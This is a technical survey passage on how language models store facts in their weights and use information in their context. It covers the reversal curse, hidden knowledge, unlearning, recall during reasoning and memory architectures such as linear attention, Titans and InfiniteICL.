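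A model can store a fact and still not state it. When a prompt claimed that London was the capital of Poland, many models stated "London", although they could retrieve "Warsaw" when the prompt left out the false claim. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) points out that models learn to predict what people would write, so a model could have inferred something and still not say it.

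Belief is the hardest to test. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) distinguish a model that writes "Michael Jordan is a basketball player" because that string of words is likely from one that has an internal link between the concepts of Jordan and a basketball player. Such a link should also affect other answers about Jordan, so a single correct sentence can't show that the link exists.

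### Right answers without a stored fact

A model can be right by guessing. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three open models, with 7 to 9 billion weights, about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Taking the most probable token at each step gave the right answer 21.2% of the time. The researchers also sampled 1,000 answers to each question. The right answer appeared at least once among them for 44.3% of the questions, but the researchers suspect that some of those right answers were guesses.

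A model is more likely to pass a test by guessing when the test allows more attempts. If it picks at random among 50 possible years, it has a 2% chance of being right with one attempt and an 87% chance ($1 - 0.98^{100}$) of being right at least once in 100 attempts.

The wording of a question can also reveal its answer. One question in *Inside-Out* was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76.1% and "Volvo" 1.2%. In 1,000 attempts, it sometimes wrote "Volvo", which counts as correct, but never "Volvo Buses". Gekhman and colleagues suggest that it may have written "Volvo" only because the word was in the question.

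A correct closed-book answer shows that training supplied something useful, though perhaps not the fact in question, because even a lucky guess depends on which answers the weights make likely. The evidence that the model learned the fact is stronger if the answer is hard to guess, the question contains no hint, and the model gives the same answer to several versions of the question.

### Biographies a model can recite but not answer questions about

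In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) showed that a model can fail to answer questions about facts it has memorized. They invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work, and wrote a six-sentence biography for each. Anya Briar Forger, for example, studied Communications at MIT and worked for Meta.

They trained a model with 124 million weights on the biographies alone. Then they fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people, so that it learned how to answer such questions, and tested it on the other half. Its training had included the biographies of the people in the test but no questions about them.

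With one biography per person, and the sentences always in the same order, the model memorized the text almost perfectly. Given a biography up to a detail such as the employer, it predicted the first token of that detail with more than 99% accuracy. But it answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. With five biographies per person, worded differently and with the sentences shuffled, it answered 96.6% correctly. A larger model, with 682 million weights, still failed after training on each single biography 1,350 times.

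To see why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to identify each detail from the model's final layer at various points in the biography. In the model trained on single biographies, the classifier for the start of the employer's name was at most 2.4% accurate until the token just before the name, where it was 99.5% accurate. In the model trained on five varied biographies, it was above 99% accurate before any of the details had appeared.

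The first model had apparently stored the employer under a key that included the earlier sentences, such as those about the birth date and the university, so a question that contained only the name didn't match that key. The results for birth dates fit this explanation. Birth dates came directly after the name in every biography, and the model correctly answered 33% of the questions about them.

Real training data is less uniform than these biographies, since a well-known fact appears in many wordings. Varying the biographies of some people also made the model better at answering questions about the others. The failure is therefore most likely for facts that appeared rarely in training, or always in the same form.

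### The reversal curse

The order of the words in training matters as well. Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on statements about invented celebrities, such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases, which always kept the name and the description in the same order. They then asked about the facts in both directions:

| Order in training | Accuracy in the same direction | Accuracy in the reverse direction |
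|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When the name came before the description in training, giving the model the description made the right name no more likely than a random one.

Real facts show a similar asymmetry. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, 79% of the time. It could name the child of the parents it had named only 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. This test is less direct than the one with invented people, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order occurred in GPT-4's training data.

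Whether the weights hold the reversed fact depends partly on what counts as holding it. The linear associative memory described earlier, $M = \sum_i v_i k_i^\top$, returns the value $v_j$ when multiplied by the key $k_j$. The information for the opposite lookup is also there, because

$$M^\top v_j = (v_j \cdot v_j)\,k_j + \sum_{i \neq j}(v_i \cdot v_j)\,k_i$$

which is the key plus some interference. But a transformer never multiplies by the transpose of its MLP matrix. Someone who inspected the matrix could recover the reversed association, while the model itself could not.

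Changing the training method can reduce the problem. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. These models did far better on reversed questions.

### Answers a model recognizes but doesn't produce

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues looked for facts that models represent internally but don't express. They defined knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. For a single question, the measure is

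$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the right answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of a right and a wrong answer}}$$

The score can come from the model's output probabilities or from its internal activations. For the internal score, the researchers trained a linear classifier on other questions to predict from the activations whether an answer was correct.

In the Volvo example, there were two right answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs. By output probability, "Volvo" ranked above three wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" above none, so $K = 3/8$. The classifier ranked both right answers above all the wrong ones, so $K = 1$. Across all questions and models, $K$ was about 40% higher in relative terms for the internal score than for the best score based on outputs. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

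For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was right. The researchers then added the right answer to the list. For 9% of all questions, the classifier ranked it first even though the model had never produced it.

This shows that a model can fail to state an answer that its activations mark as correct. But the classifier works only after the model has read the candidate answer, so the task is recognition rather than recall. Some of the 9% may also be luck, since when a model repeats the same few wrong answers, the classifier has few alternatives to the right one.

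### Recall failures in newer models

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with separate tests for whether a model encodes a fact and whether it knows it.

In the encoding test, the model received the Wikipedia text up to the answer, typically about 100 words, and had to either continue the text or answer a question about what came next. Success on either task was enough. In the knowledge test, the model answered four questions without that text, two in the original direction and two reversed. It passed only if more than half of its gradable responses to each of the four questions were correct.

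GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded between 95% and 98% of the facts. They failed to recall about a quarter to a third when they answered directly, and 11% to 12% when they used thinking, which means writing out intermediate text before the answer.

One test is stricter than the other, which widens the gap. A model with an independent 93% chance of passing each of the four questions would pass all four only 75% of the time. The Wikipedia text might also help a model infer the answer, although Calderon and colleagues chose facts that are hard to guess and switched off thinking for this test. These problems probably don't explain the whole gap. When Calderon and colleagues counted only questions in the original direction, GPT-5 still failed to recall 17% of the facts it encoded.

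Rare facts were harder to recall but only slightly less likely to be encoded. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-read fifth of Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most-read fifth. It recalled 63.3% of the encoded facts from the least-read pages, compared with 84.6% from the most-read pages.

A wrong answer is better evidence that a model lacks a fact when the model is small than when it is large. Gemma3 with 1 billion weights failed to encode 85% of the facts, while the version with 27 billion failed to encode only 23%. More than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors concerned facts it had encoded.

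Reversed questions were harder than direct ones for nearly all the models, but not when they came with multiple-choice answers. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models learn the association in both directions but have trouble recalling it in reverse. A simpler explanation is that multiple choice doesn't require a reversed association. If the options for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son include "Tom Cruise", the model can look up his mother in the original direction and check whether the name matches.

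### Using what is in the context

Berglund and colleagues found no reversal curse for facts in the prompt. If the text says that A is B, GPT-4 can infer that B is A, probably because both names have entries in the cache and attention can start from either one. Models can therefore often use information more flexibly when it is in the context than when it is in the weights.

A model may still fail to use some of what is in its context. Models overlook sentences in long texts, and small ones may copy a word while ignoring the "not" in front of it. Reading the context also depends on trained weights, and changing them can stop a model from using a sentence it has been given. Research on unlearning provides the clearest examples.

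### Using a fact after unlearning

Unlearning means changing a model's weights so that it no longer has certain information, such as a person's private details. Ideally, the model would then behave as if the information had never been in its training data. But it could still use the information if it appeared in the prompt, just as a model with nothing about Anna's keys in its weights can give their location once the prompt mentions the blue tin. *UnUnlearning* (2024) argues that even perfect unlearning doesn't stop a model from acting on harmful information that someone puts back in the prompt, so filters would still be necessary.

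In practice, unlearning often damages a model's ability to use facts given in the prompt. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (Peng, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) tested six unlearning methods on Gemma-2B-IT and Qwen3-8B. The models first learned facts about fictional authors, then unlearned some of those authors, and then answered questions about them with the relevant fact in the prompt. Gemma's performance fell by 15.5% to 100%. After unlearning with one method, RMU, the model produced repeated syllables instead of the answer given in the prompt.

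Many methods work by penalizing the model for giving the old answer, and the penalty can carry over to prompts where that answer would be right. Peng and colleagues therefore added a third term to the quantity that training minimizes:

$$J = -\lambda_f L_f + \lambda_r L_r + \lambda_c C$$

Here $L_f$ is the model's error on the facts to forget, and $L_r$ is its error on the facts to keep. The minus sign on $L_f$ means that training increases it. The new term $C$ measures how much the model's answers differ from the original model's when the prompt supplies the forgotten fact. The $\lambda$s weight the terms.

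With the new term, average scores for using the supplied facts rose from 0.54 to 0.98 out of 1 on Gemma and from 0.62 to 0.97 on Qwen. Scores on questions without the facts changed by only 2 or 3 percentage points. A model that has stopped answering from memory can evidently still answer from the text. This is less surprising because the new term trains the model on the same facts, paired with the text that supplies them.

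A model's failure to answer from memory doesn't prove that the fact is missing from its weights, even after unlearning. Peng and colleagues cite studies suggesting that unlearning may suppress information without fully removing it.

### Recognizing a name and inventing an answer

Models also have internal signals that distinguish names they can answer questions about from names they can't. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) looked for these signals in Gemma 2 using sparse autoencoders, which break a residual stream vector into a few directions from a large learned list. It classified a player, film, city or song as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if the model got all of them wrong.

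Some directions were active almost only for known names, and others almost only for unknown ones. One of the directions for unknown names was active for "Michael Joordan" and for a made-up film called "20 Angry Men". The directions separated known from unknown names in all four categories, most clearly in the middle layers.

To test whether the directions affect behavior, the researchers added one of them, $d$, to the residual stream at the last token of the name and the end of the prompt:

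$$x' = x + \alpha d$$

The direction for unknown names made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. The direction for known names had a weaker effect, but it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player whom it had originally said it couldn't identify. The direction for unknown names also made the heads that normally extract attributes from a name attend to it less.

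This suggests how some invented answers arise. If recognizing a name makes a model less likely to refuse, it may write something plausible even when it can't retrieve the particular fact. Ferrando and colleagues didn't test this directly, because they left out entities that fell between known and unknown. The directions might track how familiar a name is rather than what the model has stored about it. In 2025, Anthropic also described known-entity features in one of its models.

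The studies in this section therefore use "know" and similar words for quite different things:

| Study | Test | Sense of "know" |
|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Answers questions after reading only the biography | Retrievable by a question |
| Berglund and colleagues | Gives the right name or description | Stated |
| *Inside-Out* | Ranks right answers above wrong ones | Recognized when supplied |
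| Calderon and colleagues, "encodes" | Completes the fact in its original context | Stored, as shown by one kind of prompt |
| Calderon and colleagues, "knows" | Answers all four questions | Retrievable in several ways |
| Peng and colleagues | Answers without the fact in the prompt | Stated |
| Ferrando and colleagues | Gets at least two attributes right | Stated, as a sign of what is stored |

None of these studies tests belief. Calderon and colleagues come closest by asking for the same fact in different ways, but they don't check whether the model uses that fact to answer other questions.

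### A passage in both the training data and the prompt

Suppose a user pastes an encyclopedia article about the Space Needle into the prompt and asks which city the tower is in. If the model learned the same article in training, it has two ways to produce "Seattle", and the answer doesn't show which it used.

Deleting the article tests whether the model can answer without it, and changing "Seattle" to "Denver" in the article tests whether the answer follows the text. A model might well answer "Seattle" without the article and "Denver" with the altered one. Either its training or the article would then have been enough to produce the original answer, so there may be no single correct account of which one it came from. Blocking attention to the article wouldn't fully settle this either, because the text in the context can change what the MLPs contribute.

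Researchers usually avoid the problem by inventing their material, so that the information can have only one source. They did this with the fictional biographies, the fictional authors and the random tokens used to detect induction heads.

### A recalled fact that becomes context

Information can also pass from the weights into the context within one answer. When a model writes out its reasoning, each sentence becomes part of the text it reads from then on. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied this with factual questions that don't need multi-step reasoning.

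In one test, researchers asked Gemini-2.5-Flash to name the tenth king of Nepal. Without reasoning, it gave the wrong name. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and answered correctly. The researchers then took the facts from its reasoning, removed the statement that named the tenth king, and put the rest in the prompt with reasoning switched off. The model still answered correctly. When they replaced the facts with meaningless text of similar length, it named the seventh king.

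The nine kings came from training, but by the time the model answered, they were also in the context. Attention could read them from the cache as it would read a document supplied by the user, and the cached copy would disappear at the end of the run. The answer still had to come from the weights, because the list didn't contain it.

Recalled facts aren't the only reason why reasoning helps. In another test, the researchers replaced the model's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy with a single attempt was:

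| Condition | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| "Let me think." repeated | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary reasoning | 27.9% | 56.9% |

The meaningless text produced 77% of the gain from reasoning on one set of questions and 87% on the other. Extra tokens give the model more positions to compute at, and their cache entries can store the results even when the text is meaningless. The content of the reasoning mattered more when the model had many attempts, and lists of recalled facts clearly outperformed meaningless text of similar length.

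The same process can turn a mistake into context, because a false fact enters the cache in the same way as a true one and attention's lookup doesn't check whether it is true. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of answers were right when all the checked facts in the reasoning were correct, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions probably cause both false facts and wrong answers. When attempts at the same question were compared, the difference was much smaller but remained.

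Models may not make the best use of this process. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning models recall facts better when the prompt tells them to think step by step, and that further training can improve their recall.

### A name that calls up stored facts

A prompt can also help a model retrieve a fact without containing it. In Yamin and colleagues' example about Paris being in Italy, the name "Eiffel Tower" in the prompt leads the model to retrieve the tower's location in Paris, which it learned in training. They consider this harder than asking what language people would speak in Paris if it were in Spain, because the model has to retrieve the tower's location before it can connect the question to the premise.

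Closed-book questions work the same way, since the question is context. Calderon and colleagues' encoding test goes further by supplying the text that originally surrounded the fact. Failing a closed-book question is weak evidence that the model hasn't stored the fact, because a different cue might have worked.

### Hazy recollection and working memory

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, popularized a simple version of the two-memory description in 2025. He compared knowledge in the weights to a hazy recollection of something read long ago, and information in the context to working memory. It follows that pasting in an important document is better than relying on the model to remember it. The evidence mostly supports this. Models can infer "B is A" from "A is B" when the fact is in the prompt, but not when they learned it in training, and their recall from training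 is worst for rare facts.

"Hazy" is partly misleading, though. The model trained on single biographies remembered the wording almost perfectly but couldn't use the content, whereas people usually remember a text's content better than its wording. A person with a hazy memory also tends to sound unsure, but a model can state an invented answer fluently. "Working memory" overstates what models can do with long prompts, which they can hold in the cache without using reliably.

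Karpathy compares weights with context, and neither his comparison nor the four inferences require facts to be in MLPs. The results on biographies, reversed questions and unlearning would mean the same if attention layers held half of the facts. Someone deciding whether to supply a document only needs to know whether the model can reliably retrieve the information without it. Which component stores a fact matters for other purposes, such as choosing which matrix to edit or explaining why a particular cue fails.

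## Cases that fall between the two memories

Some results show that the effect of a text can be expressed mathematically as a change to the weights, which blurs the distinction between context memory and parametric memory. Some designs mix the two in practice, either by writing text into the weights as the model reads or by training a cache before any text arrives.

### A context rewritten as a change to MLP weights

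In an ordinary transformer, attention to the context changes the vector that the MLP receives but not the MLP's weights. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) showed that one could get the same output by leaving out the context and changing the MLP's first weight matrix instead.

Let $a(C,x)$ be the vector that reaches the MLP at token $x$ when the model reads the context $C$, and $a(x)$ the vector that reaches it without the context. If $W$ is the MLP's first matrix, the required change is

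$$\Delta W = \frac{W\big(a(C,x)-a(x)\big)\,a(x)^\top}{|a(x)|^2}$$

To check this, multiply the new matrix by $a(x)$. Since $a(x)^\top a(x) = |a(x)|^2$, the fraction cancels:

$$(W+\Delta W)\,a(x) = W a(x) + W\big(a(C,x)-a(x)\big) = W a(C,x)$$

The rest of the MLP then receives the same numbers as with the context, so it produces the same output. In a real transformer, part of the context's effect also bypasses the MLP through the residual stream, so the full version adds a vector.

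For example, let $W$ be the identity matrix, $a(x) = (1,0)$ and $a(C,x) = (1,1)$. The context has added $(0,1)$, and

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad (W+\Delta W)\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

This doesn't mean the MLP has stored the context. The weights stay fixed when the model runs, and the model never computes $\Delta W$. Calculating it requires $a(C,x)$, which attention must first produce from the context. The change also works for only one token. If the next token's vector is $(0,1)$, the new matrix returns $(0,1)$, as it would without any context, so that token needs a different $\Delta W$.

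The result is also too general to reveal much about language models. It holds for untrained weights, for any layer that starts by multiplying its input by a matrix, and for any earlier layer that can take a context as input, including a recurrent one. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends it to all token positions, later layers and layer normalization, which brings it closer to real transformers, but it is still a mathematical identity.

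Dherin and colleagues also claim that the context acts like training. If one adds the context one token at a time, the successive matrices follow the formula for gradient descent. They acknowledge that any series of additive changes can be written this way. Better evidence comes from their experiment on a transformer trained to fit straight-line relationships, in which they either put new examples in its context or trained its MLP on them. On this simple task, both lowered the error in similar ways, and the calculated $\Delta W$ pointed in much the same direction as the weight changes from training.

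The formula for $\Delta W$ is almost the one that Meng and colleagues used to write false facts into an MLP. If one leaves out the part of their method that protects other facts, both become

$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,k^\top}{|k|^2}$$

where $k$ is the key and $v$ the value it should return. Here, $k = a(x)$ and $v = W a(C,x)$. Dherin and colleagues suggest that editing a fact and reading a context therefore involve the same mechanism. But this formula gives the smallest change to any matrix that makes $k$ return $v$, so it would appear in both cases even if the mechanisms had nothing in common.

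### Layers that keep the text in a matrix of fixed size

Some models do compute a change of this kind as they read. Linear attention removes the softmax from ordinary attention, so the values are scaled directly by how well their keys match the query. The sum can then be rearranged:

$$y_t = \sum_{j \le t}(k_j \cdot q_t)\,v_j = M_t q_t, \qquad M_t = M_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top$$

The matrix $M_t$ is a linear associative memory, like the one used earlier to store capitals, but the model fills it while reading the text rather than during training. Once the model has added a key and a value to the matrix, it can discard them. If keys and values have 128 numbers each, the matrix has $128^2 = 16{,}384$ numbers, however long the text is. A KV cache for the same head would grow by 256 numbers with every token and exceed that size after 64 tokens.

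Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, proved that this is equivalent to a design from the early 1990s in which a "slow" network, trained by gradient descent, sets the "fast weights" of another network as it processes its input. The slow network corresponds to the trained matrices that produce the keys and values, and the fast weights correspond to $M_t$. Despite their name, fast weights are activations in the usual sense, because they depend on the current text and disappear after the run.

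A matrix of fixed size can hold only a limited number of key-value pairs before they interfere with one another. Adding each new pair to the matrix also makes it hard to update a fact. Suppose the text first says that Anna's keys are in the blue tin and later that she moved them to a red jar. Let $(1,0)$ be the key for "Anna's keys", and let the values be $(1,0)$ for the tin and $(0,1)$ for the jar. After both sentences, the matrix returns the sum of the two values, $(1,1)$, which doesn't show which location is current.

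The delta rule solves this by subtracting what the matrix already returns for a key before adding the new value. With a key of length one, it is the same formula as for editing a fact:

$$M_t = M_{t-1} + (v_t - M_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^\top$$

In the example, the matrix returns $(1,0)$ for Anna's keys, so the layer writes $(0,1) - (1,0) = (-1,1)$. After that, the matrix returns $(0,1)$, the jar.

Many recent layers also let old entries fade. Gated DeltaNet, which Qwen3.5 uses, combines fading with the delta rule. In the form given by *MemOnce*, it is

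$$M_t = \alpha_t M_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - \alpha_t M_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^\top$$

The model computes $\alpha_t$, which determines how much of the old matrix to keep, and $\beta_t$, which determines how strongly to write the new pair. Mamba-2, another common design, lets entries fade but doesn't subtract the old value before writing the new one. Unlike an ordinary KV cache, both designs can lose information about a sentence that is still in the text, and in this respect they are closer to human short-term memory.

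### Which layers retrieve in hybrid models

Hybrid models combine linear-attention or other recurrent layers with a few ordinary attention layers, so they hold the text both in fixed-size matrices and in a KV cache. Two studies from 2026 examined how models use these two forms of memory together.

In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) gave hybrid models a list of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for the value of one word. Qwen3.5-9B has 32 layers, and every fourth one uses ordinary attention. When the researchers removed all layers above a certain point, the model did no better than chance unless it kept layer 19, an ordinary attention layer, so that layer apparently performs the first successful lookup.

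The linear-attention layers just before it, layers 16 to 18, determine what it looks up. Zeng and colleagues tested pairs of prompts that contained the same list but asked about different words, such as "banana" and "ginger". They copied the output of layers 16 to 18 at the last position from the banana prompt into the ginger prompt. In 99% of pairs, the model then gave the value for the word in the prompt they had copied from. Copying the output of any other group of linear-attention layers never had this effect. Copying only the matrices in which layers 16 to 18 keep the text also worked in 99% of cases.

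The next experiment tested whether linear-attention layers 16 to 18 affect the query or the keys of layer 19. The right entry received the most attention in only about half of the prompts when the query was computed without these layers, but in every prompt when the keys were computed without them. So the linear-attention layers mainly build the query, and ordinary attention looks up the entry.

A simple knockout would have missed this, because the model still answered every question correctly when layers 16 to 18 were blocked. The share of layer 19's attention on the right entry fell from 83% to 6%, but later attention layers found the entry. In Granite4.0-1B, which had no such backup, accuracy fell to zero. The work is more spread out in the two largest Qwen3.5 models tested, where no single group of linear-attention layers could redirect the answer, but copying several groups together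 did so in 98% and 75% of cases.

*The Key Handoff* (Kale, Baser and Vishwanath, 2026) used questions that need two lookups. The text might say that the ball belongs to Alice and that Alice is in the garden, and then ask where the ball is. The question doesn't mention Alice, so the model has to find her name before it can look up her location.

In an experiment on Nemotron-H, researchers copied the residual stream at the last position from one story into another. Suppose Alice is in the office in the first story and the garden in the second. If the copied vector contains only "Alice", the model should look her up in the second story and favor "garden". If it already contains the answer, the model should favor "office". The vector acted mostly like "Alice" before the last attention layer and like "office" after it. Attention accounted for 95% of the change from name to answer in one version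 of the task and 86% in another, although only four of the model's 28 layers that combine information across tokens are attention layers.

Some recurrent layers can also retrieve an answer themselves. Kale and colleagues replaced the matrices in the layers after the last attention layer with matrices from a story in which Alice and Bob had swapped places. In these matrices Alice was now in the kitchen, but in the rest of the model she was still in the garden. In Nemotron-H, this multiplied the probability of "kitchen" relative to "garden" by 2.7. Three other hybrids showed a smaller effect, and three showed none. When they instead swapped two places that the question wasn't about, the factor in Nemotron-H was only 1.06, so the layers were retrieving the location of a particular person.

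The effect was too weak to change which answer was most likely. If "garden" had been 20 times as likely as "kitchen", the effect would still have left it about seven times as likely. It is also unclear what a model needs to show the effect. Nemotron-H didn't show it when the answers were numbers, and one model showed it although the larger model it was derived from did not.

The two studies are compatible. Both found that attention does most of the retrieval, and Qwen3.5-9B ends with an attention layer, so no recurrent layer comes after it that could retrieve anything. But recurrent layers also hold some of the text, so blocking attention in a hybrid doesn't remove all access to the text.

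### Writing the text into weights

The matrix in linear attention can also be seen as a very small model that trains itself on the text. Suppose its task is to return the value $v$ when given the key $k$, and its error is $|Mk - v|^2$. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\theta$ changes it to

$$M - \theta\,\nabla|Mk-v|^2 = M + 2\theta\,(v - Mk)\,k^\top$$

which is the delta rule, apart from the size of the step. If the matrix already returns the right value, the error is zero and nothing changes.

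Test-time training, which means continuing to train part of a model while it is in use, extends this idea. In a 2024 design by Yu Sun and colleagues, a small model inside the layer updates its weights $W$ with a gradient step for each token, $W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta\nabla\ell(W_{t-1}; x_t)$, where $\ell$ is its error on the current token and $\eta$ is the learning rate. This small model can be more than a single matrix.

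In Titans, Behrouz and colleagues use an MLP for this purpose and add two terms to the update:

$$g_t = \nabla\ell(M_{t-1}; x_t), \qquad s_t = \eta_t s_{t-1} - \theta_t g_t, \qquad M_t = (1-\alpha_t)\,M_{t-1} + s_t$$

$M_t$ stands for all the weights of the MLP, and $\ell$ is again the squared error between the value it returns and the value it should store. The gradient $g_t$ is called "surprise" because it is large when the MLP predicts the value badly. The term $\eta_t s_{t-1}$ carries over some surprise from earlier tokens, so the model also stores what follows a surprising event. The factor $1-\alpha_t$ lets old information fade. To retrieve information, the model runs a query through the MLP without updating the weights.

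The main part of the model still uses attention, but only over a limited stretch of text. In one version, the model adds what it retrieves from the MLP to the current passage as extra tokens and applies attention to both. Ordinary training sets the matrices that produce the keys and values, but the model sets the MLP's weights as it reads the text. An MLP can therefore serve as context memory if the model can change its weights while reading.

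Behrouz and colleagues report that Titans outperformed recurrent models, including the one by Sun and colleagues, and transformers with the same context window. It performed about as well as transformers that could read the whole text, and it could find hidden information in texts of more than two million tokens. These results come from models with at most 760 million weights, so they don't show how well the method works in large models.

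In InfiniteICL, Cao and colleagues change the weights of an existing language model. They look for new weights $\theta'$ that make the model respond without a text $c$ as it did with the text under the old weights $\theta$:

$$P_{\theta'}(y) = P_{\theta}(y \mid c)$$

The method has three steps:

1. The original model reads the text and writes 200 questions with answers and 200 other continuations.
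2. The software keeps the 200 items for which having the text makes the most difference to the model's probabilities.
3. A copy of the model, which doesn't see the text, is trained to give the same probabilities as the original model.

This supplies the transfer from the context window to the weights that *Nested Learning*, in its amnesia comparison, says is missing. However, it takes a lot of compute. With 512 tokens per item, the first step produces about 205,000 tokens for a text of at most 8,000 tokens.

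Cao and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3 8B by writing the first 90% of each text into the weights and leaving the last 10% in the prompt. On average, the model scored 103% of what it scored with the full text. This relative score was 84% for recalling facts, 98% for learning a task from 300 examples, and 117% for using statements that changed known facts. The last figure may be high because training on a statement that contradicts the weights reduces the conflict between them.

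Only part of the 84% comes from the new weights. With just the last 10% of the text and no training, the model scored 31.4 on the fact questions, compared with 53.6 with the full text. The method is therefore better at transferring skills than exact details, at least in this test.

For longer texts, Cao and colleagues repeated the process passage by passage, up to two million tokens. Their model kept only 0.4% of the text in the prompt and did better than a model that read the text directly. But the model that read directly could take in only 128,000 tokens, so it had to skip the middle of anything longer.

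### Training what attention reads

The keys and values in a cache can also be learned in training instead of computed from a text. Prefix tuning, for example, leaves all of a model's weights unchanged and trains a short list of keys and values for each layer. Attention uses them as if they belonged to earlier tokens.

In addition to its MLP, Titans places a few trained vectors in front of every text, and attention computes keys and values from them. Because attention at each position can't use later positions, the text can't change these vectors' cache entries. They do much the same job as the persistent vectors of Sukhbaatar and colleagues. Behrouz and colleagues intend them to store knowledge of how to do a task, but also mention that they can absorb some of the excess weight that attention tends to put on the first few tokens of a text. An improvement from adding them would therefore not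 prove that they store knowledge.

Cartridges, a 2025 method, trains a cache to replace a particular document. Much like InfiniteICL, it aims to make the model answer as if the document were in its context. But Cartridges changes only the cache, so an operator can load the document for one conversation and leave it out of the next. InfiniteICL changes the weights, so removing a document afterward would require the original weights or some form of unlearning.

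A cache made from ordinary reading can also last longer than one run. *MemOnce* saves one eighth of the vectors from the model's final layer, and these can stay on disk between sessions. When new text arrives, it selects the most relevant saved vectors, and small trained MLPs turn them into keys and values for every attention layer. At one million tokens, this reduced the active cache of Qwen3.5-4B by a factor of 1,313, and *MemOnce* reports that the model did better on five memory tests than with the full context. The information comes from the text, but attention can use it only after the trained MLPs convert it.

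### Moving learned associations out of the MLPs

Other designs leave context memory as it is but change where parametric memory is stored. MemoryLLM, for example, stores precomputed MLP outputs in a table. Memory layers, which researchers at Meta described in 2024, replace some MLPs with a very large list of trained keys and values. The model uses only the few best matches for each token. DeepSeek's Engram, from 2026, uses the last few tokens to look up trained vectors.

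A table indexed by several tokens has separate entries for "Michael Jordan" and "Michael Duncan". Such names are hard for MLPs because they overlap when represented as sums of vectors. The table can't help if the relevant words are far apart, or if the text refers to Jordan only as "he", so attention and the remaining layers still have to handle those cases.

In *MemSFT*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) put new associations in a second language model. They began with a real lookup table, built from training examples in a specialized field. Each key was the vector entering the last MLP at some point in an answer, and each value was the token that came next. Given a new vector, the table finds similar keys and predicts the tokens stored with them. The researchers then trained the second model, which has 8 billion weights, to make the same predictions, so the system can run without the table.

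This memory model runs next to the main model, whose weights never change. A small network decides how much each contributes to the next token:

$$p = (1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{main}} + \lambda\,p_{\text{memory}}$$

The value of $\lambda$ changes from token to token, so the system can rely on the memory for a technical term and on the main model for the rest of the sentence.

On a set of 21 biology tasks, Qwen3-8B scored 5.07 alone and 42.84 with the memory. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the score to 37.34 but lowered the average on general tests from 80.56 to 67.04, whereas adding the memory hardly affected general performance. The same memory worked with a main model of 235 billion weights. For Qwen3-8B, the comparison is somewhat unequal because the memory doubles the number of weights. The tasks also include predictions about DNA and proteins, so the memory may contain skills as much as facts.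 Still, the result shows that a model can use learned associations stored outside its own attention layers and MLPs.

### Source, component and duration in each case

The last column of the table shows where each case departs from the two-memory description, which pairs the context with attention and a single run, and training with MLPs and lasting storage:

| Case | Source | Component | Duration | Departure |
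|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\Delta W$ in the rewriting by Dherin and colleagues | Context | Attention, since no MLP weight really changes | One run | None |
| Matrix in linear attention | Context | Recurrent layer | One run, or until it fades | Component |
| MLP updated by Titans | Context | MLP | Until it fades or is reset | Component |
| Text processed by InfiniteICL | Context, later training | The model's weights | Until the weights change | Component and duration |
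| Vectors saved by *MemOnce* | Context | Attention, with the help of MLPs | Until someone deletes them | Duration |
| Prefix tuning, trained vectors in Titans, Cartridges | Training | Attention | Until someone removes or retrains them | Component |
| Memory layers, Engram, table in MemoryLLM | Training | Lookup table | Until someone changes the table | Component |
| Memory model in MemSFT | Training | A second language model | Until someone retrains it | Component |

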